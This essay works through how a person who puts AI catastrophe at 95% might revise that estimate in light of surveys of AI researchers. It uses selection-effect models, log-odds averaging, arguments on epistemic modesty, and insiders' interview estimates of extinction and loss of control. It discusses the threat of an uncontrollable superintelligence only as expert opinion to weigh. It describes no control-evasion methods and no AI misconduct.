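Coxon, who worked at two of the companies, claims that senior people are more afraid in private than they sound in the press. He was in a good position to hear whether this is true, but he names nobody and gives no private figures, and people who share his fears are more likely to confide in him than people who think he is exaggerating. His claim is reasonable evidence that some senior people say less than they believe. It doesn't show how many do, or how far their public and private estimates differ.

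Some public estimates leave room for a higher private one. Hubinger says "above 10%", and Nanda says "at least 10%", which he considers absurdly high for such an outcome. Either could privately believe 40% without having said anything false. A pessimist who lists both estimates as 10% treats a lower limit as a best guess and makes the list look more reassuring than it should.

Employees have several reasons to hide fears about AI. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Employees may also worry about losing their jobs, lowering the value of their shares or sounding hysterical.

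AI companies also have reasons to advertise the danger. The Los Angeles Times reports the cynical view that the biggest companies stress it because they want regulation that would hinder new competitors. Describing a product as frightening can also make it seem powerful. This suspicion fits executives better than a researcher who gives up his shares, and Coxon insists that the fear is not a marketing stunt. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind nevertheless encourages people to be suspicious of her on this point, because an AI company pays her.

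Optimists can be overrepresented or underrepresented in the same way. Some will volunteer a low number to defend their field, especially after alarming headlines. Others will think the question too silly to answer. Yann LeCun calls any number a wild guess, although Scribner reports that he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton also calls such figures wild guesses, but he gives one. If people who distrust such numbers are mostly optimists, lists of published estimates will make experts look more worried than they are.

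Journalists also influence whose estimates are heard, because they prefer people who disagree sharply. Scribner's selection runs from Yampolskiy to LeCun, which is useful for showing the range of views but not for finding a typical one. Scribner reports Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while Field reports it as 99%. The odds implied by the first figure are about a hundred times higher.

People's willingness to speak also depends on who has already spoken. Two days after Coxon resigned, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano had been worried for years, so the pessimist learns little from his worry. His words "very near term" might be new evidence if something he saw recently changed his mind about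 the timing.

Confidential surveys would avoid much of this. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has invited staff at six frontier companies to answer an anonymous survey about their concerns and how freely they can raise them, and plans to publish a report. But employees with a complaint have more reason to answer a survey run by a whistleblowing organisation, even an anonymous one, which creates a selection problem. The pessimist would learn more from a survey that asked a random sample of staff for their risk estimates and recorded whether they work on capabilities or safety.

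### Twelve interviews and what they can prove

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can control advanced AI systems, has published the fullest testimony from inside the companies. In 2026 it released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda gave his "at least 10%" in the same series, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

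Palisade relied on its own contacts, which produced a surplus of safety staff, but these 12 people were also filtered in other ways. Palisade acknowledges that mostly people with something to say agreed to talk. When SMARTmania wrote about the series, Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. It also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, is Palisade's executive director.

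Palisade deserves credit for being open about this problem, which is common. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on an earlier set of interviews, warns that all the participants already accepted to some extent that AI might be an existential risk.

Irving's testimony alone is enough to refute the claim that nobody with experience inside a frontier company takes extinction seriously. But the interviews provide almost no evidence of how many employees agree with him. If only 2% of 11,000 employees put the risk at 50% or more, that would be 220 people, more than enough for a series of 12 interviews. Palisade could have made much the same videos if 40% of employees thought so.

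Irving's estimate is one of the most alarming in the series, but it is still far below the pessimist's 95%. This gap is weaker evidence against the 95% estimate than it seems, because anyone who thought the risk was that high would probably have refused to work for these companies.

She should also avoid counting the same people more than once. Coxon, Hubinger, Nanda and Phuong all signed the July statement. A petition, a resignation, a reply to the resignation and a series of interviews partly involve the same few people, though in a news archive they look like four or five separate waves of concern.

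### Combining the filters

A filter can raise or lower the estimates a pessimist sees, depending on whether they come from a confidential survey of people in the field or a collection of public statements.

| Filter | Whom it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining because AI seems promising | Probably optimists | Weak: the main data concern dates, and outsiders in one tournament were less worried than AI experts |
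| Joining to make AI safer | Worried people | Fair that it happens, including in capabilities work, but nobody knows how often |
| Leaving over the danger | Optimists, mostly in surveys of capabilities staff | Fair that it happens, weak on its size |
| Speaking publicly | Unclear | Weak: there are plausible motives on both sides, and Coxon's claim is second-hand |

The ratios for successive filters multiply. Suppose optimists are twice as likely as worried people to enter the field, even counting the worried people who join to make AI safer, and that worried people leave at 20% a year and optimists at 5%, as in the earlier company. After three years, optimists are about 3.3 times as likely as worried people to have joined and stayed. If the original population was evenly divided, a confidential survey of everyone who remained would find that 77% were optimists, even if they all responded.

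Public statements could look quite different. If worried staff are half as likely as optimists to speak up, 87% of the people the pessimist hears from will be optimists. If they are twice as likely, 63% will be. She doesn't know which is closer to the truth, so she can't tell whether public statements exaggerate or understate the optimism of the people still in the field. She can at least make a reasonable guess about a confidential survey, which probably makes the people who could have joined look somewhat calmer than they are.

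## Updating a near-certain estimate

The pessimist starts at 95%. The median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey is 10%, but she suspects that the researchers share some of their errors and that optimists were more likely to join the field. She can either count the researchers' opinions as votes or average their estimates with her own. All her inputs are guesses, so the results mainly show which guesses affect her updated estimate.

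The 95% has to be her estimate from the arguments, before she considers what anyone else believes. If she started at 99% and came down to 95% because so many researchers disagree, she has already made the update.

### Counting votes

The simplest method is to count each effective voice equally. If worried and benign voices are equally strong evidence, each worried voice cancels a benign one. She then divides her odds of 19 to 1 by the likelihood ratio once for each remaining voice.

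| Net benign voices | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 1.18, after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 25% | 79% |

Ten net voices are hard to get. If three-quarters of the voices are benign, she needs twenty effective voices, fifteen benign and five not, so the error correlation can't be above 0.05. The count also depends on what she calls benign. With the cut-off at 10%, the 2024 survey splits almost evenly, and her estimate would hardly change. That seems wrong, since nearly everyone in the survey gave a much lower estimate than hers.

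The right-hand column applies only if all the opinions she hears are benign, because benign and worried opinions don't cancel one for one in a selected field. In the example of the 1,000 graduates, a worried member's opinion had a ratio of 1.91, enough to cancel almost four benign ones. Fifteen benign opinions and five worried ones would therefore *raise* her estimate, to about 98%. With a filter that strong, she should expect about 86% of the field to be optimists if AI is safe and 73% if it is dangerous. Fifteen out of twenty is 75%, which is closer to the figure for dangerous AI.

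Using the effective number as a vote count is also only an approximation, since the formula describes the accuracy of an average. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, two people's mistakes have a correlation of about 0.11, so a very large group counts as about nine voices. If 70% of the group say that AI is safe, that leaves a net 3.7 voices for safety with a ratio of 1.63 each, and the pessimist ends at 76%. The exact answer was 83%, so in this case the vote count gives the crowd somewhat too much weight.

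### Averaging the estimates

A vote count treats estimates of 1% and 9% the same. To account for the difference, the pessimist can convert the estimates to log odds and average them, weighting each by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its error variance.

new log odds = (her log odds ÷ her variance + group's log odds ÷ group's variance) ÷ (1 ÷ her variance + 1 ÷ group's variance)

Her 95% is 1.28 on this scale, and the group's 10% is −0.95. Suppose her own error variance is 1, meaning her odds are typically wrong by a factor of ten. With 1,489 researchers, the private errors almost average out, so the group's variance is almost equal to the variance of the shared error.

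If the shared error also has a variance of 1, the two estimates get equal weight. Their base-10 log odds average 0.16, which is odds of 1.45 to 1, or 59%. If the shared error has a variance of 4, meaning the group's odds are typically wrong by a factor of a hundred, the group's estimate gets a quarter of the weight of hers, and she ends at 87%.

Suppose selection has made the group's estimated odds of catastrophe 2.7 times too low, which is an error of 1 in natural log odds, or 0.43 in base 10. Correcting for it moves the group's centre from 10% to 23%, and with a shared variance of 1, her final estimate is 71%.

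| Shared-error variance | Correction to the group's odds | Group's centre | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10% | 59% |
| 4 | none | 10% | 87% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 23% | 71% |
| 4 | × 2.7 | 23% | 89% |
| 1 | × 10 | 53% | 82% |

The group's centre here is the median, because a single answer of 0% is minus infinity in log odds and would make their average meaningless. Averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, is also a choice. A discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, an online analysis of uncertainty in risk estimates, treats it as a sound default but accepts that there is a reasonable case for simple averages. A simple average of 95% and 10% is 52.5%, so the choice of averaging method affects the result less here than the variances do.

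### Why the two methods disagree

The methods make different assumptions about where the researchers' opinions come from. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives an example in which two experts put the risk at 15% and 20%. If each has independent evidence, their combined estimate is 4.2%, lower than either, because each has found separate reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely. If they have read the same articles and judged them differently, Lohn recommends a method that works much like averaging, which gives about 17%.

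The 4.2% also depends on the experts' initial estimates. The calculation assumes that both started at even odds and then found evidence against catastrophe. If both had started at 10%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and the combined figure would be 28%.

If the pessimist counts votes, she treats the researchers' opinions as new evidence to add to her own. With enough votes, her estimate can fall below every estimate she has heard, as it did with the hundred opinions at the beginning. If she averages, she treats the opinions as competing interpretations of the same evidence, and her estimate can never fall below the group's centre. She also allows for errors in her own interpretation, whereas in counting votes she takes her 95% as given.

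Averaging fits her case better, because she and the researchers have mostly had access to the same published arguments. The vote count would fit better if many of them had separate unpublished results. On the vote count, moving from 95% to 59% is equivalent to about six net votes at a ratio of 1.5, and moving to 87% to two and a half.

### Which inputs matter

The number of people in the survey makes little difference. If the shared and private errors both have a variance of 1, averaging with ten researchers takes her to 62%, and averaging with all 1,489 takes her to 59%. The group's central estimate matters more, since the 2023 median of 5% would have taken her to exactly 50%.

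How far a pessimist should update depends mostly on how large she thinks the group's shared error is compared with her own. To stay at 90% without any correction for selection, she has to believe the whole field's average estimate is typically about 2.4 times as far from the truth as hers, in log odds. To stay at 94%, she has to believe it is five times as far. A pessimist who finds these ratios plausible should be able to explain why.

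A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn suggests splitting an estimate into three shares that add up to one: support for catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. One pessimist at 95% might have shares of 0.95, 0.05 and 0, while another might have 0.19, 0.01 and 0.80.

Suppose both pessimists receive independent evidence with shares of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. Dempster's rule, one of the methods that Lohn explains, multiplies every share in one estimate by every share in the other, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. The pessimist who admits no ignorance ends with an estimate of 92%, and the one who is 80% ignorant ends with 28%. So before updating, a pessimist should consider how much she knows as well as which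 conclusion her evidence supports.

### The case for modesty

*Epistemic modesty* means judging how likely you are to be right from facts about people like you, such as how often they are right and how many equally good judges disagree with you. Gregory Lewis (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017) defends a very strong version, in which your own conviction should nearly always count for no more than that of one other equally competent person.

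In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges who have discussed all the evidence about a tree. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees would settle on 60%. Adam and Beatrice know everything the onlooker knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should settle on 60% too. If Adam then raises his estimate because of the leaf shapes that convinced him, he counts the leaves twice, since his 80% already included them.

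On this view even 59% is too high, because it gives the pessimist's own estimate as much weight as the whole field's average. If she is like the informed outsider in the earlier example, her own estimate gets about 23% of the weight, and her updated estimate is 27%.

Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%, even though most people are believers, because believers didn't reach their views independently and selection explains much of the support among philosophers of religion. A modest person can therefore make all the corrections for dependence and selection. When experts disagree as widely as AI researchers do, Lewis also recommends having little confidence in any answer, which counts against both 95% and a confident 1%.

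One of the two well-known problems with modesty arises when it is applied to itself. Lewis admits that few of the relevant experts accept his strong version, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He replies that many theories have this trouble, and he exempts modesty from its own rule, an exception he concedes is inelegant.

Modesty can also harm the group, since people who defer to each other stop contributing their own opinions. Lewis suggests keeping two estimates, one for how things look to you and one for what you believe after taking other people's opinions into account. The pessimist could then keep publishing 95% as her own impression, which others need for their averages, while acting on a lower estimate.

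### The case against it

Yudkowsky, a near-certain pessimist, rejects modesty as a general rule. He argues that a good reasoner uses everything she knows about her own thinking, while a modest person ignores most of this and asks only how often people who consider themselves good reasoners are right. By the same logic, he says, you should give a probability of about a third that you are asleep now, because dreamers usually think they are awake. But when you are awake, you have much better evidence than a dreamer does.

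He also points out that hardly anyone is consistently modest. Those who recommend deferring to the majority usually make an exception for religion, and so rely on their own judgement about whom to trust.

These arguments seem right against the crudest kind of modesty, but they don't show that a person's evidence about her own reliability is good enough to justify an estimate of 95% on this question. Someone who is awake has many ways to check that she is, while the pessimist has never seen a prediction of this kind succeed or fail.

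In a discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduces the dispute to two claims that an opponent of modesty needs. The experts' incentives must be so bad on a fair number of subjects that a careful outsider can do better, and the outsider must be able to tell reliably which subjects those are. The second claim is harder to support. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that a sloppy reasoner will "detect inadequacy every time" she looks for it, whether or not it is there.

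A track record could settle this, but people disagree about the record too. One participant in the discussion thinks Yudkowsky and his circle have a very strong one. Lewis sees one big success, AI, and little else. That success is awkward for critics of near-certain pessimists because it is on the same subject. But recognising early that AI would be important is different from knowing that it will end in catastrophe, and many people who recognised its importance early give much lower estimates.

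Yudkowsky doesn't ignore disagreement either. He says he has learned to hesitate before disagreeing with a few particular people, after finding that they were right when he had expected to be. So a pessimist who shares his view of modesty can still change her estimate because of what particular people think. If she trusts Paul Christiano's judgement as much as her own, averaging her 95% with his 46% in log-odds gives her 80%.

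### Explaining away the other side

Many pessimists would object to this because they think they know why the researchers are wrong. Perhaps the researchers haven't read the arguments, or their salaries depend on not believing them. On this view, once you can explain a mistake, the fact that many people make it is no longer evidence. A related view is that once you have examined the other side's reasons and found them weak, the disagreement provides no further evidence.

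An explanation for the low estimates can remove their value as evidence completely, but only if it makes them equally likely whether AI is safe or dangerous. "They are paid to be optimistic" could be such an explanation if pay entirely determined the researchers' opinions. If pay only encourages optimism, and researchers who see real danger are still somewhat less optimistic, their estimates keep some weight.

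The pessimist also has to be sure that the explanation is complete. Suppose she would stay at 95% if it is and move to 59% if it isn't. If she is 70% sure that it is complete, her estimate should be about 84%. To end up at 94%, she would have to be 97% sure, and people can rarely justify that much confidence in a theory about other people's motives.

Examining the other side's arguments has the same weakness. If the pessimist tends to misjudge arguments about AI, she will have misjudged the researchers' arguments as well as her own. Her verdict on theirs then partly reflects that tendency, so she can't use it to rule the tendency out.

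Lewis asks anyone who wants to dismiss a group of experts, "How are you better?" He describes several ways in which the dismissal can fail, and they apply quite directly here:

- The fault may affect only one of the experts' advantages. AI researchers have no record of forecasting catastrophes correctly, but neither does the pessimist, so that only makes them even on this point. They may still know more about how the systems work.
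- The fault may apply to the critic as well. If researchers believe what their colleagues believe, the pessimist should check whether she does too.
- The fault may be real and affect only the experts, yet leave them more reliable than the critic overall. Drug companies have bad incentives, but it is still easier for them to get good results from a drug that works.
- There may be another group of experts who don't have the fault and still disagree with her. If the pessimist dismisses all capabilities researchers, she can turn to the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026. They know the arguments well, and the filter on them favours worry. Their median was 25%, and averaging with it at equal weight takes her to 72%.

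Lewis suggests that people who think they have an argument the experts have missed should show it to the experts and see how many change their minds. The 2023 adversarial collaboration came close to this test, and the sceptics hardly changed their minds. A pessimist can reply that those sceptics were stubborn, but she should have predicted before the test how much a decisive argument would change their views. The test is less damaging to her case against ordinary survey respondents, since many of them have never heard the arguments.

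### If nobody has special knowledge

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to both high and low estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, as car insurers do. She can derive it from a reliable model, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record.

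They think all three fail for AI. Nothing in the past is similar enough, no theory covers the question, and success at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. They found that forecasters' written reasons in the 2022 tournament were the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer. Combining many forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters share the same biases.

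They argue that a forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks enormously without anyone noticing. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another does too but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart from their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

This makes it hard to know whether 1% or one in a million is the better estimate of AI risk, but the same difficulty doesn't apply to an estimate of 95%. If someone gave 95% to events that happen one time in ten, a few questions would be enough to show the error. The pessimist's estimate is hard to check because there are no comparable questions on which to test her.

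If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the pessimist has little reason to move towards the researchers, because even a thousand estimates made without special knowledge are only guesses. But if nobody has special knowledge, she doesn't either, so her 95% loses its support along with their 10%. To keep her estimate, she would have to show that her arguments for catastrophe are an exception.

Their argument is strongest as a claim about policy. They hold that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that a number based on intuition isn't such a reason. A person deciding what to believe can't wait for such reasons, because she still needs some probability when she chooses a career or a cause to support, and "nobody knows" would be a strange basis for choosing 95%.

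They also look for bias mainly in one direction. They suggest that AI researchers overestimate the risk because people who enter the field already believe AI can transform the world, and that forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction. In a footnote, they say they left out reasons people might underestimate the risk because those who want restrictive policies have the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for a policy debate, but not for estimating a probability, where guessing too low is as much an error as guessing too high.

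### The pessimist's own filter

The pessimist's criticisms of AI researchers also apply to her. She probably met the arguments for expecting catastrophe through a community of people who found them convincing. People who were unconvinced mostly left or never joined, and few spent years writing replies. The forecaster Nuño Sempere makes this objection to the community that worries about AI risk, and Rob Bensinger, who has worked at Yudkowsky's institute, disputes it.

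Such a filter affects the arguments as well as the people. Even if there are as many good arguments against expecting catastrophe as for it, a community that formed because of the danger will find, polish and circulate more of the arguments for it. A newcomer who reads everything will therefore find the arguments for expecting catastrophe more numerous and better developed.

A one-sided list of arguments doesn't by itself prove bias, because it may simply reflect the truth. There are more good arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat, and nobody blames selection for that. But people with no stake in the answer have checked the Earth's shape in many ways. The pessimist has to ask whether her community would have produced much the same list if AI were safe. A community founded on a worry probably would have, to a considerable extent.

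The arguments may still be good, and she can judge them one at a time, but she has less reason to assume she has already heard the best objections.

Finding bias on the other side doesn't rule out bias on one's own. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that people may see others as biased because they discount their own biases, according to The Philosopher, a magazine that reviewed his work. Explanations based on incentives are especially easy to turn against the people who offer them. AI developers profit if the risk seems low, and safety researchers' jobs would lose their purpose if it were low. Without evidence of how strong each motive is, the two accusations are about equally credible.

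Suppose the pessimist accepts this and discounts both sides, raising her own error variance and the group's from 1 to 4. The weights are equal again, so averaging gives 59%, the same as when both variances were 1. But she should be much less sure of the result.

If she is less sure of her own reasoning, 95% is hard to justify even before she hears from anyone else. Suppose her odds of 19 to 1 are equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. The right figure is then either 99.5% or 65.5%, and the average is 82.5%. If her odds could be off by a factor of a hundred either way, the average is 58%. The errors don't cancel, because a probability of 95% can fall much further than it can rise. The same effect would pull the figures in the averaging table towards 50%, especially the higher ones.

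She might answer that her 95% already allows for her own mistakes. That is consistent, but then the arguments as she reads them must support a figure well above 95%. She would also have to explain how she knows that a view formed in a small, like-minded community needs so little correction.

The symmetry is imperfect. The two communities may differ in how well they know the arguments, how open they are to criticism and how strong their filters are, and a pessimist with evidence of these differences can discount the two sides unequally. The symmetry also constrains optimists. A researcher who estimates the risk at 1% and discounts both sides has to raise her estimate, which is further from 50% in log odds than the pessimist's.

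### Common mistakes

A few good objections to the survey justify giving its estimates less weight, but people who reject the head count often give them none. Even if the group's typical error is three times the pessimist's, averaging lowers her estimate from 95% to 92%.

Another mistake is to correct only one side's estimates. A pessimist who raises the researchers' 10% because of who joins the field, but accepts the safety leaders' 25% without adjustment, is choosing corrections by which way they move the estimate. An optimist makes the same mistake by dismissing the safety leaders as an echo chamber while treating the AI Impacts survey as a neutral sample.

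The pessimist can also easily penalise the researchers twice for the same fault. Suppose she sets the shared-error variance at 1 partly because she suspects that the entry filter favours optimists, and then also multiplies the group's odds by 2.7 to correct for that filter. The multiplication removes the expected shift of 0.43, so she should subtract its square, 0.19, from the variance. The group's variance is then 0.81, and she ends at 66% instead of the 71% she reached with the double penalty.
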